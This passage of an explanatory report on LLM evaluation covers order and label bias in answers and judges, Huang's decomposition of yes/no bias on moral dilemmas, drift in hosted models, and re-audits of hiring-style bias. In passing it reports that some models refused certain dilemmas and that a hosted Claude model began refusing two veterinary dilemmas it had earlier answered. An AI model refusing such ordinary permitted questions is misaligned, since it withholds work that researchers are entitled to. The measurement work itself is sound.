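The smallest model is clearly the most biased, but size explains little among the others, although Li, Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased. DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, varied more than Qwen3-32B in three of the four settings. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped more reliably, except with GPT-5.2.

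Results in English also may not hold in other languages. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-5.2's difference rose from 3.6 points in English to 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 2.9 in English to 29.5 in Arabic. Li, Li and colleagues call models with extended reasoning "nearly immune" to position effects, but their multiple-choice evidence comes from two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias to remove.

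Some tests find that order has almost no effect. In *Maya a1* (2026), rotating the options changed gemma4-31b's answers on 0% to 2.4% of items in three small classification sets. The model was at least 96% accurate on these sets, so few items were close enough for order to change the answer. *Bits or permutations?* cites an experiment by Tamba (2026) that supports this explanation. Across four commercial models, Tamba could detect position effects only where accuracy was roughly 60% to 95%. A model can therefore appear unaffected by order on an easy test even if order would change its answers to harder questions.

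### First place or the letter A?

Options are normally lettered in order, so moving the answer "eligible" from the top of the list to the bottom also changes its letter. If the model then chooses it less often, either the new position or the new letter could be the cause.

The following table uses invented data to show how to distinguish a model that favours the first option from one that favours the option labelled A. Each cell gives how often the model chooses "eligible".

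| | "Eligible" comes first | "Eligible" comes second |
|---|---|---|
| **Its letter is A** | First-place model 70%, letter-A model 70% | First-place model 30%, letter-A model 70% |
| **Its letter is B** | First-place model 70%, letter-A model 30% | First-place model 30%, letter-A model 30% |

An ordinary swap compares only the top-left cell with the bottom-right one. Both models fall from 70% to 30%, so they look identical in this test. A crossed design runs all four cells. The effect of place is the average of the left column minus the average of the right column, which is 40 points for the first-place model and zero for the letter-A model. The effect of the letter is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row, which is zero for the first-place model and 40 points for the letter-A model.

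Two of the cells list B before A, an unusual order that might itself affect the model. A tester can repeat the experiment with labels that have no natural order, such as two symbols.

Many studies don't vary the options' letters and positions independently. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) put the right answer in each of the four positions and found that some models avoid option D, but acknowledges that this design can't separate the effect of the letter from that of the position. Li, Li and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation. Chujie Zheng and colleagues pointed to the letters as a main cause of the bias in 2023, but *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, describes the direction of the bias as still in dispute. The distinction matters because a developer can replace the letters with the full text of each option but must still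 list the options in some order.

### Candidate answers shown to a judge

Developers often have a model compare two answers and choose the better one. If the model chooses answer X over answer Y, it should still choose X when their order is reversed. The test presents every pair in both orders.

Early work by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that language models used as judges tend to favour the answer they read first. Some newer judges tend to favour the second. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined comparisons of summaries in which the order affected the verdict, and counted how often each judge favoured the first or second summary.

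| Judge | Affected comparisons | Favoured first place | Favoured second place | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

GPT-4o-mini's preference for the second answer doesn't hold in every study. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the model usually chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The sample is small, but the reversal suggests that a developer can't use the bias measured in one study to correct a judge's choices in another task.

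*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 0.5 when models judged every pair in both orders. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, so the answer in one position won about 69% of Qwen's comparisons. Reasoning judges generally did better, but of three that the researchers expected to stay below 0.05, only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

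A judge can score near zero and still be inconsistent. If it always picks the answer shown first in 20 of 100 pairs and the answer shown second in another 20, its score is zero even though order decides 40 pairs. Counting contradictions directly avoids this problem. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested 1,120 pairs in both orders and found that the two verdicts contradicted each other 25% of the time for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76% of the time for Llama3-8B. Some of these contradictions may not be due to order, since a judge can also give different verdicts on identical input.

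Order matters most when the two answers being compared are similar in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). *Tampered ML* (2026) found that order can also change the choice when one option is worse. Its judges compared a sound research design with a version containing a planted flaw, and often chose the sound one in only one of the two orders. When Claude Opus 4.6 did this, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, even though it chose the flawed design when the order was reversed.

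### Premises and documents

The order of premises also doesn't affect what logically follows from them. "Sarah has £4,000 in savings" and "the savings limit is £16,000" lead to the same conclusion whichever comes first. But order can affect meaning in ordinary prose. In "The limit is £16,000. It does not apply to pensioners", swapping the sentences leaves "it" without a referent. If two letters about a change of address are undated, a caseworker may be able to work out which came later only from their order in the file. A tester should therefore shuffle only self-contained statements, and add dates to documents before shuffling them.

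Xinyun Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that models solved logic problems more often when the premises were listed in the order a proof uses them. In experiments with documents, Nelson Liu and colleagues described an effect called "lost in the middle", in which models miss information in the middle of a long input more often than information near either end.

Li, Li and colleagues tested whether this effect persists in newer models. They gave the models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and put that document in five different positions, from first to last. In English, accuracy varied by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4's accuracy varied by 6.2 points.

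The two smallest differences may be mostly noise. Each figure comes from 500 questions, and if a tenth of the answers changed at random between right and wrong from any one position to another, the best position would typically score about 2.3 points higher than the worst. The experiment therefore shows no large effect for the stronger models in English. It doesn't rule out a large effect for inputs much longer than 20 documents, or for questions that require combining facts from several documents.

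### Separating the word, the place and the verdict

Even yes-or-no questions have an order, because the instruction "answer yes or no" puts one word first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) has the most thorough crossed design for such questions, covering 20 moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill a tyrant. In each dilemma, one option breaks a moral rule or harms someone for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. Huang sent 1.35 million requests to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, which differ in the model or its reasoning setting. The main results use 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer the other two.

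The basic test asks "Do you approve?" and, in a separate request, "Do you oppose?" A consistent model that says yes to one should say no to the other. Let *p*₊ be the probability that the model backs the rule-breaking course when "yes" is the answer that backs it, and *p*₋ the probability when "no" is. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1,  b = p₊ − p₋.

The sum *z* measures the model's view of the dilemma, from −1 (always against) to +1 (always for). The difference *b* measures the model's bias towards answering "yes", and is negative if the bias is towards "no". Suppose a model says yes to "approve" 30% of the time and yes to "oppose" 10% of the time. It then supports the course of action with probability 0.3 in the "approve" form and 0.9 in the "oppose" form, so *z* is 0.2 and *b* is −0.6. The model mildly favours the course of action but has a strong tendency to say no.

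This *b* still mixes the word with its place. Huang therefore ran each pair with "yes or no" and again with "no or yes". If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the values of *b* in those two versions, then

position = (d₁ − d₂) / 2,  word = (d₁ + d₂) / 2,

and the two parts add up to *d*₁, the bias that an ordinary test would report.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest such bias, −0.91. It answered "no" about 95% of the time, whether the question said "approve" or "oppose". The word accounts for −0.70 and position for −0.21, where the minus sign means a bias towards the option printed second. Both effects favour "no" when the question says "yes or no", but they oppose each other when it says "no or yes", and the bias shrinks to about −0.5. The exact figures are uncertain because Huang's software could read all the replies in only 43% of the planned comparison groups for this model.

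A model that answers "yes" is both choosing a word and giving an affirmative verdict. To separate the two, Huang had models answer with neutral labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. Each question had eight versions, covering every combination of approve or oppose, the meaning of the letters, and the printed order. Huang uses the term "verdict attachment" for a model that still gives the affirmative verdict more than half the time across all eight.

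With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-5.6-Luna had an ordinary bias of only −0.08, with an interval that included zero, so it would pass a standard test. But its verdict attachment was +0.42 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58), the largest of all, which means it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time. The attachment also appeared with four other pairs of labels and at all three effort settings Huang tried, though more reasoning reduced it.

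Huang concludes that a balanced yes-no test misses Luna's largest bias. But Luna said "yes" about 49% of the time when it answered in words, so a product that asks for yes or no would show little overall bias on these questions. The word "no" may have cancelled the attachment, or the attachment may arise only when labels replace words. In either case, switching from words to letters can change the answers.

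The same eight versions separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its place. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 mainly favored the letter B (−0.40, against −0.08 for second place), while Sonnet 5 mainly favored second place (−0.22, against −0.07 for B). The Sonnet 4.5 figures rest on only 11 dilemmas, but the contrast suggests that the disputed question of whether letter or place matters more has different answers for different models.

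### What happened when Huang reworded the questions

"Approve" and "oppose" may not be exact opposites, because a person can do neither. In the supplement, Huang reran the experiment on three configurations with questions about opposite actions (an invented example is "Should you break the promise?" and "Should you keep the promise?"). Everything else stayed the same.

| Model, without reasoning | Wording | Ordinary bias | Word | Position | Verdict attachment, A/B labels |
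|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Approve/oppose | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Opposite actions | −0.96 | −0.85 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Approve/oppose | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Opposite actions | −0.94 | −0.58 | −0.36 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Approve/oppose | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Opposite actions | −0.35 | −0.29 | −0.06 | +0.13 |

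The finding about the two Claude models still holds, since both lean heavily towards "no". Luna's verdict attachment fell to +0.13, with an interval from −0.03 to +0.28 that includes zero, so the finding about Luna mostly doesn't hold. The fall is clear, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.47, and drift probably doesn't explain it, because identical prompts sent in both rounds gave almost the same average result.

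The +0.42 therefore describes how Luna answers approve-or-oppose questions with neutral labels, not a general preference for saying yes. Huang states this limit in the supplement but not in the abstract. Luna's apparent balance also depends on the wording. With the new questions, an ordinary test would have shown a clear bias towards "no". Huang also found verdict attachment in Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4-mini but didn't run the reworded version on them, so the broader claim that several of the newest models have this hidden bias remains untested.

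The large number of requests doesn't make up for the small number of dilemmas. In Huang's simulation, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time. The general finding is more reliable, because 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one bias larger than 0.05 after a correction for multiple comparisons.

### Why close decisions show more bias

Huang also rated each model's view of every dilemma on numerical scales, which gives a score *θ* without a yes-or-no question. The biases were largest where *θ* was near zero. A formula describes this pattern:

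p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s),  p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s),

where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), *m* is the model's susceptibility to the word or position, and *s* is small if the model moves abruptly from one answer to the other. With *m* and *s* both at 0.2, a dilemma with *θ* = 0 gives probabilities of 73% and 27%, a bias of 0.46. At *θ* = 0.8 they are 99% and 95%, so the bias is only 0.04, although the model is exactly as susceptible.

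A small measured bias can therefore mean either that the model has little bias or that the test had too few close calls to detect it. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning showed almost no pull from either word or position, even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it. Gemini 3 Flash also looked almost unbiased, but only three were close calls for it, so the test had little chance of exposing a bias. The benefits office's test set needs borderline claims, because clear-cut ones will reveal almost nothing about bias.

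The formula predicts averages better than single answers. Huang fitted it to Haiku 4.5's answers and predicted the results for ten new dilemmas before looking at the yes-or-no replies. The predicted average word bias was −0.44 and the observed average was −0.49, but predictions for individual dilemmas correlated only weakly with the results (0.20 for word bias and 0.39 for position bias).

### Averaging over orders

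The most common remedy is to run every input in several orders and average the results. If each option appears in each position and carries each letter equally often, any constant preference for a position or letter cancels out, and the tester doesn't need to know which of the two the model favors. For a judge comparing two answers, two orders are enough. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses a stricter version, which counts a win only when the judge picks the same answer in both orders. Running several orders takes at least twice as many requests, and the stricter rule produces more ties among answers of similar quality.

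Averaging gives a fairer estimate of a model's overall view but hides how much that view depends on order. In Huang's notation, it keeps *z* and discards *b*. A model that is evenly split on a dilemma has *p*₊ = *p*₋ = 0.5, while a model that always says "no" has *p*₊ = 0 and *p*₋ = 1. Both have *z* = 0, so averaging makes the second model look evenly split too.

An average can also hide how many individual decisions change. *Bits or permutations?* shows that when every option appears equally often in every place, the overall imbalance between letters is exactly the product of two numbers:

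overall imbalance = flip rate × imbalance among the questions that flip.

Two models can have the same imbalance of 4 points if one flips 10% of its answers with a strong lean one way (0.10 × 40) and the other flips 40% with only a slight lean (0.40 × 10). The second is far less consistent, but the imbalance doesn't show it. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found this problem in judges that score answers against a rubric. Using a fixed order instead of a balanced arrangement changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts, and on 21% to 38% even for the judge with the least average bias.

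An average across orders may also not match the behavior of the system in use. If a model approves a claim 90% of the time when "eligible" is listed first and 50% when it is listed last, the average is 70%, but an office that uses only one of these orders will get a rate of 90% or 50%. The office should either report both figures or also run every real claim in several orders. When the results differ, a caseworker can decide.

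### Calibration and free-text answers

Calibration is meant to remove the bias from a single run. The tester sends a prompt with no real content, such as "N/A" in place of the question, and records the probability the model gives to each label. The tester then divides the probabilities for a real question by these and rescales the results to add up to 1. The label with the highest result is the corrected answer. Suppose the empty prompt gives A 60% and B 40%, and the real question gives A 55% and B 45%. The ratios are 0.92 and 1.13, which rescale to 45% and 55%, so the corrected answer is B.

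Calibration needs fewer requests than trying every order, but it requires label probabilities, which, according to *GYROval*, hosted APIs rarely expose. It also assumes that the bias measured on an empty prompt is the same on real questions. Huang's results cast doubt on this assumption, because the bias changed with the wording and the type of label.

*GYROval* concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy when an API returns text alone. Huang offers another, in which the model states its decision in its own words and a second model records which course it chose. Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, recorded the same definite decision for 97.5% of 23,035 replies. In each of the few cases where they disagreed, one judge found no clear decision. Reversing the order of the options given to the judges never turned a decision into its opposite.

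The free-text decisions also matched the numerical ratings well, with a typical correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas. This supports the method for choices between two clearly described actions. The method is weaker on replies that hedge. Huang read 120 deliberately difficult replies without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with one judge on 88% of them and with the other on 78%. Almost all the disagreements were about whether the reply contained a decision. A benefits office could send such replies to a caseworker.

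Asking for free text removes the model's bias toward particular labels and answer words, but other effects of order can remain. The model still reads the facts of the claim in some order, so the office has to shuffle the documents to find out whether that order affects the decision.

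## Repeated measurements of hosted models over time

A tester can detect an order effect at any time by sending the same request in two orders, but detecting a change over time also requires answers from before the change. When users complained in mid-2023 that GPT-4 was getting worse, most of them were relying only on their impressions.

In the first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

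Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, soon pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on such a test and one that always answers "composite" scores zero, though neither can tell primes from composites. They thought the model's default guess had changed, not its mathematical ability.

They also objected to the scoring of a programming test, which counted a reply as correct only if it ran exactly as written. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. Chat windows use these marks to display code, but a program containing them won't run, so the score fell even where the code was sound.

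Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers. On the balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the June version, which called about 99% of all the numbers composite and recognised only 12 of the 500 primes, the same 2.4% as before.

The March version is harder to judge. If it still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. That could reflect real skill, but a model could also score 84% by looking only at the last digit. About two thirds of the composites in the test's range are even or end in 5, so the model would only have to reject those numbers and call all the rest prime. Chen and colleagues read the March version's working for eight numbers and found it mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions. This is some evidence of real checking, but eight replies are too few to be sure.

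Their other results show more clearly what changed. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. A happy number is one that eventually becomes 1 when you repeatedly replace it with the sum of the squares of its digits.

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, step by step | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
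| Prime or composite, answer only | 59.6 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 60.4 |
| Counting happy numbers, step by step | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Counting happy numbers, answer only | 27.0 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 27.6 |

GPT-4's accuracy fell most on prompts that asked it to reason. Its average reply to the step-by-step prime question shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version ignored the instruction and gave only an answer. On happy number questions that didn't ask for reasoning, it did slightly better in June. GPT-3.5 improved on primes, partly because its March version tended to write "No" before working out that the number was prime. Even if GPT-4 was no worse at arithmetic, developers whose prompts relied on its earlier behavior lost accuracy.

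OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate dated snapshots, and Chauvin and colleagues point out that they were explicitly not the same version, so the study doesn't show a secret change. It shows what happened to people whose model name moved from the March version to the June version. Testing whether a provider keeps a snapshot fixed requires sending the same requests to the same dated name repeatedly.

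### Log probability tracking

Frequent testing is expensive if every check uses a full set of questions. DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues made monitoring much cheaper by recording token log probabilities instead of the model's answers.

1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. Depending on the provider, the API returns between 5 and 20 of them.
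2. Collect the same number of replies from two periods. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest value on that list, because its true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period, then average the absolute differences between the two periods over all the tokens.
4. Use a permutation test to check whether the result is larger than chance would explain.

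The third step gives the test statistic

S = (1/m) × Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where *m* is the number of tokens, and *āᵢ* and *b̄ᵢ* are the averages for token *i* in the first and second period. Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.8 and −2.6 in the first period and −0.7, −1.5 and −2.7 in the second. The differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so *S* is 0.2.

Even a prompt unrelated to benefit claims, such as "x", can reveal a change in the model that handles them, because retraining or compressing a model usually alters numbers throughout it. This shifts its scores for almost any next token. The log probabilities show those scores almost directly, without the noise of randomly drawing a token.

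To validate the method, the team made 58 variants of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, 290 variants in all. Some variants had 1 to 512 steps of extra training. Some had LoRA training, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters. In others, the team deleted some of the model's parameters or added random noise to them. The team compared each original model with itself 1,000 times as a null test, and each variant with its original 1,000 times, using ten replies per side for each prompt.

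They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that comparing the original model with an altered one gives a larger difference than comparing the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table compares log probability tracking with Model Equality Testing, which compares whole replies, and with repeated runs of 100 algebra questions from MMLU.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly tests |
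|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

Tracking is clearly cheaper. Its overall advantage over the algebra questions is less certain because the intervals overlap, although it did much better on some kinds of change. It reliably detected the deletion of about one in 1,000 of a model's weights, while the algebra questions needed one in 16 to be deleted and Model Equality Testing needed one in two. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA training. The team mixed in other users' requests to vary the batches, but the experiment still had less noise than a commercial service because everything ran on one type of GPU, while a provider may use several.

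### What the monitor found

Chauvin and colleagues then sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months in 2025, though they followed the average endpoint for less than three months. For every hour, they compared two adjacent windows of 24 replies, each covering about a day. They had no record of when the models had really changed, so they set a high threshold, flagging a change only when *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

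A value of 1.0 means that the typical listed token became about 2.7 times more or less likely. In the validation experiment, the method could detect a single step of extra training. The field monitor was much less sensitive, so it counted only large shifts.

It flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Two of these appeared at both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there were 35 separate events. Fireworks had nine in 4.1 years of combined observation across its endpoints, and Chutes had eleven in 13 years. All but three of the 37 involved open-weight models, which anyone can download. Hosting companies can change how they run these models even though the weights are public.

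None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change in 6.9 years of combined observation. At the average rate for all providers, 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, there would have been about six changes. If changes occur independently, the data are compatible with a true rate at OpenAI of up to about 0.43 per endpoint per year. Microsoft's Azure service had one suspected change on a gpt-4o endpoint during the same months.

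No provider confirmed any of the 37 shifts. Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about the earlier shifts in June and July 2025. Fireworks and xAI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The shifts are too large to be ordinary noise, but the log probabilities don't show whether a provider replaced a model, compressed it or moved it to other machines. One of the shifts at Chutes was probably superficial, because only the text of the tokens changed and the probabilities stayed the same.

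The method also needs providers to return log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which raises the cost of each check. The method can also miss a change that does not affect the first token, such as a setting that shortens long replies.

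### Does the same snapshot have good and bad hours?

The team followed gpt-4o-2024-08-06 from June to December 2025, and it was one of the OpenAI endpoints in which they detected no change. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) tested the same snapshot within that period, from 5 August to 31 October 2025, and concluded that its accuracy varies with the time of day and the day of the week.

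The researchers used one question from the German Physics Olympiad, about how long two batteries can light two bulbs. The question lists four statements, only one of which is correct. Replies earned 0.25 points for each statement correctly accepted or rejected. The researchers sent the question ten times every three hours at a temperature of 1, and the 6,930 replies averaged 0.632 out of 1.

They looked for cycles using Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of measurements into regular waves and measures how strong each one is. A simple daily rhythm would show as a peak at 24 hours. If the daily rhythm differs between weekdays and weekends, peaks should also appear at about 21 and 28 hours.

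Six frequencies passed Tschisgale and Wulff's significance threshold, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. They attribute about 20% of the variation between the three-hourly averages to these cycles, and estimate that the cycles together span 0.139 points from lowest to highest. They suggest that providers may save computing power at busy times, for instance by sending requests to a compressed version of the model.

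The log probability monitor detects abrupt and lasting shifts, so finding none doesn't rule out a regular cycle. Its two adjacent windows each cover a whole day, so both contain the same busy and quiet hours, and a daily cycle averages out. A weekly cycle wouldn't cancel completely, but what remained would probably be too small to register. If a token's probability rose from 56% to 70%, about the size of the reported swing, its log probability would change by 0.22. The monitor needed an average change of 1.0 to detect a shift.

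But the evidence for the cycle is itself weak. The analysis tested nearly 90 frequencies, each at the 5% level, so about four should pass by chance. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would pass about 28% of the time in a series with no cycles. Tschisgale and Wulff did not correct for the number of tests.

The 20% figure is no more reassuring. For pure noise analysed with the study's settings, the threshold is about 3% of the variance per frequency, so six chance peaks just above it would seem to explain about 18%.

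The total variation also suggests that cycles explain almost nothing, because random draws alone could produce nearly all of it. Single replies had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten should have a variance of about 0.26² / 10 = 0.0068 from random draws. The published figures imply a variance of 0.0069 for the whole series.

The pattern of peaks also gives little support for daily and weekly rhythms. There is no peak at 24 hours, and the one expected at 28 hours appeared at 30.9. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute the mismatch to the limited resolution of their analysis. They also allow for peaks at combinations of multiples of the daily and weekly frequencies, but these combinations occur at every seventh of a cycle per day, so almost any peak would fall near one.

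The study also used only one physics question, so it can't show whether performance in general varies in cycles, as Tschisgale and Wulff acknowledge. They propose testing other tasks and providers, as well as models on local machines with no other users. They have published their data, so anyone can check whether the weekly pattern in the first six weeks predicts the next six. A better test would look for cycles in hourly log probabilities, which have no noise from random sampling.

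Neither study found a lasting change. Tschisgale and Wulff found no significant trend in scores over their three months. Their advice to spread measurements over a full week is still sensible, because it takes little extra effort and protects against possible cycles, though nobody has yet demonstrated any.

### A fixed name with less reasoning behind it

In the study of moral dilemmas described earlier, Huang found stronger evidence that a hosted service can change while the model's name stays the same. Huang sent matching questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, using the same client program both times. Anthropic promises to keep such a model fixed, but the promise doesn't cover the software around it, and Anthropic's documentation says that changes to that software produce "minor differences".

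The clearest difference was in how much the model reasoned. With reasoning set to low effort, it reasoned before answering these questions in 59% of runs in June and in none in August. At the maximum setting it still reasoned, but wrote about 20% less than in June. It also began to refuse two dilemmas about veterinary medicine that it had previously answered.

With reasoning off, one measure of the effect of order shrank by about half, from −0.176 to −0.091. Another measure, which compares answers to "approve" and "oppose" questions, was −0.273 both times, so a tester who monitored only that measure would have missed the change. The first result comes from only 11 matched groups of questions, so its size is uncertain, but two larger comparisons showed similar reductions of 41% to 48%.

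Noise is unlikely to explain the loss of reasoning, because 97.5% to 98.8% of the answers agreed when Huang repeated identical prompts to Claude models two to four weeks apart. The cause is unknown, and Huang found no announcement of the changes.

A change like this could matter more to the benefits office than a small shift in log probabilities. Earlier experiments found that reasoning often makes answers less sensitive to irrelevant text and to the order of options. If a provider's software starts skipping the reasoning on routine claims, the office may lose that protection without having changed the model name or the effort setting. Many APIs report how many tokens a model spent on reasoning, so the office should store that number with every test result.

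### The date on the calendar and the date in the prompt

Huang's comparison has a possible confound. The client program added a short standard text to every request, which differed between June and August only in the client's version number and the date. The model could therefore read that it was August. There is no obvious reason why this would stop it from reasoning, but a similar idea about dates became popular in 2023.

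In December of that year, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy and was leaving tasks unfinished. OpenAI replied that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November. Some users then proposed the "winter break" hypothesis. On this view, the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December, and it did less work too when its system prompt gave a December date.

Rob Lynch, a developer, tested whether the stated month affects the length of GPT-4 Turbo's replies. He used OpenAI's API to give the model the same programming task under two system prompts, one saying that it was May and the other that it was December. The 477 replies for May averaged 4,298 characters and the 477 for December averaged 4,086, about 5% fewer. A standard significance test gave a p-value of about 0.0000002. Ian Arawjo, an AI researcher, then repeated the experiment and didn't find a significant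 difference.

The failed replication doesn't settle the matter, because a rerun with too few replies can miss a real difference. Lynch's figures imply that the length of single replies had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. With that much variation, a rerun with 80 replies per month would detect a true difference of 212 characters only a little more than half the time. It would need roughly 190 replies per month to have a 90% chance.

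Lynch repeated one task many times, so despite the tiny p-value, his test shows at most that the written date affected replies to that task. Shorter code is also not necessarily a sign of laziness.

Lynch's test couldn't show that GPT-4 had changed in December, whatever the true effect of the date written in the prompts. He sent both sets of prompts at about the same time, so the service was the same for both. A model can get the date only from its input, while the real date matters because the provider may have changed something between one test and the next.

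To separate the effect of the written date from the effect of real time, a tester needs a crossed design. In May, the tester sends each question with "May" in the system prompt and again with "December", then repeats both versions in December. The difference between the two versions on the same day is the effect of the written date, and the difference between the two rounds for the same version is the effect of real time. If the app fills in today's date, both change together, and the tester can't separate their effects by comparing May with December.

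The benefits office can remove the written date from its prompt or fix it, as long as no rule depends on it.

### How long an audit stays valid

New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year. To test how well such evidence holds up over time, Facchini repeated an audit of gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, a dated OpenAI snapshot, exactly one year later.

On 14 September 2025 and 14 September 2026, the model received the same 5,400 prompts, byte for byte, about investing in a start-up. In the first round it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. A year later the gap was €12,966. In 2025, founders with French names received 0.30 standard deviations more than those with White American names, but this advantage was gone in 2026.

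A joint test of nine such effects found that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005), but none of the nine changes was significant by itself once Facchini allowed for multiple comparisons and for the use of only 36 names. The joint test's p-value may also be too small, because tests of many effects at once tend to understate p-values when the data contain few clusters. Facchini used a resampling method to guard against this for the single effects but seems not to have used it for the joint test.

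A third round five weeks later supports the finding. The gap between elite and other universities was nearly the same as in the second round (0.38 standard deviations, against 0.37), and none of the nine effects had changed detectably. But the records from 2025 don't include the name of the model that replied. The result is moderate evidence that the system behind the model name changed, possibly through version drift, a change in how OpenAI served the model, or an unannounced replacement of the model. The log probability study doesn't contradict this result, since that study's data end in December 2025.

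Results can also differ after only five weeks. Between September and October 2026, the elite gap for Claude Fable 5.1 grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, and the change remained significant after correction. Facchini retested each model only once, so it is unclear whether this was a lasting change or normal variation between runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap was 0.27 in one half of a single run and 0.42 in the other.

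Product drift occurs when the provider replaces the model. The audit still describes the old model accurately, but the organisation no longer uses it. With DeepSeek's successor model, the elite gap in the amount received by funded founders fell from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in the chance of getting any funding rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who repeated only the measure of amounts would have reported a much smaller bias, although the new model favoured elite founders more strongly overall.

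The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. Founders from elite universities received more in all 16 runs, across models from five providers. Facchini therefore suggests auditing a whole class of models, since a bias they share is likely to persist when one model replaces another. It is reasonable to apply a finding of bias to later models, but much riskier to apply a finding of no bias, because the next model may have a bias that the audited one lacked.

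Providers' stated notice periods apply to retiring a model, but providers usually publish no date for changes in how they serve an existing one. OpenAI and Mistral state a period of six months for generally available models, but each gave only three months for its model in this study. Anthropic promises 60 days. Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, gives two to three weeks, and Google states no minimum for its stable models. Facchini found no contract that guarantees a stable model or notice of a change to a particular one.

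The monitoring data don't support a single expiry date for all audit findings. Chauvin and colleagues found an average rate of large shifts at which 58% of endpoints would have at least one within a year, if shifts happened at random. But the rate varied by provider; it was 2.2 a year at Fireworks and zero at OpenAI. A shift in the response to "x" also doesn't prove that an audit's findings have changed.

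It makes more sense to run a new audit when there is evidence that the model has changed. Facchini recommends one whenever a provider announces a retirement or redirect, or when the version information in its replies changes. Where the API allows it, log probability tracking can also flag possible changes at low cost. For other endpoints, the benefits office can regularly rerun a small, fixed set of borderline claims with the applicants' names swapped.

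Some scheduled tests are necessary even if no alarm goes off. The apparent change in gpt-4.1 came without an announcement, and a monitor that reads one token might not detect that a model has stopped reasoning. How often to test depends on how many wrong decisions the office could tolerate before finding out. If it decides 1,000 borderline claims a year and a change affects 5% of them, the office could make nearly 50 wrong decisions before a yearly audit detected the change, or about four before a monthly check did.

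## Comparisons of the same model across hosts, APIs and chat apps

A tester can compare two channels on the same day, without needing old records, but it is hard to know whether both are running the same model. If the model is open-weight, the tester can run a copy to check what a host is serving. With a closed model such as GPT or Claude, only the developer knows what the app and the API are running.

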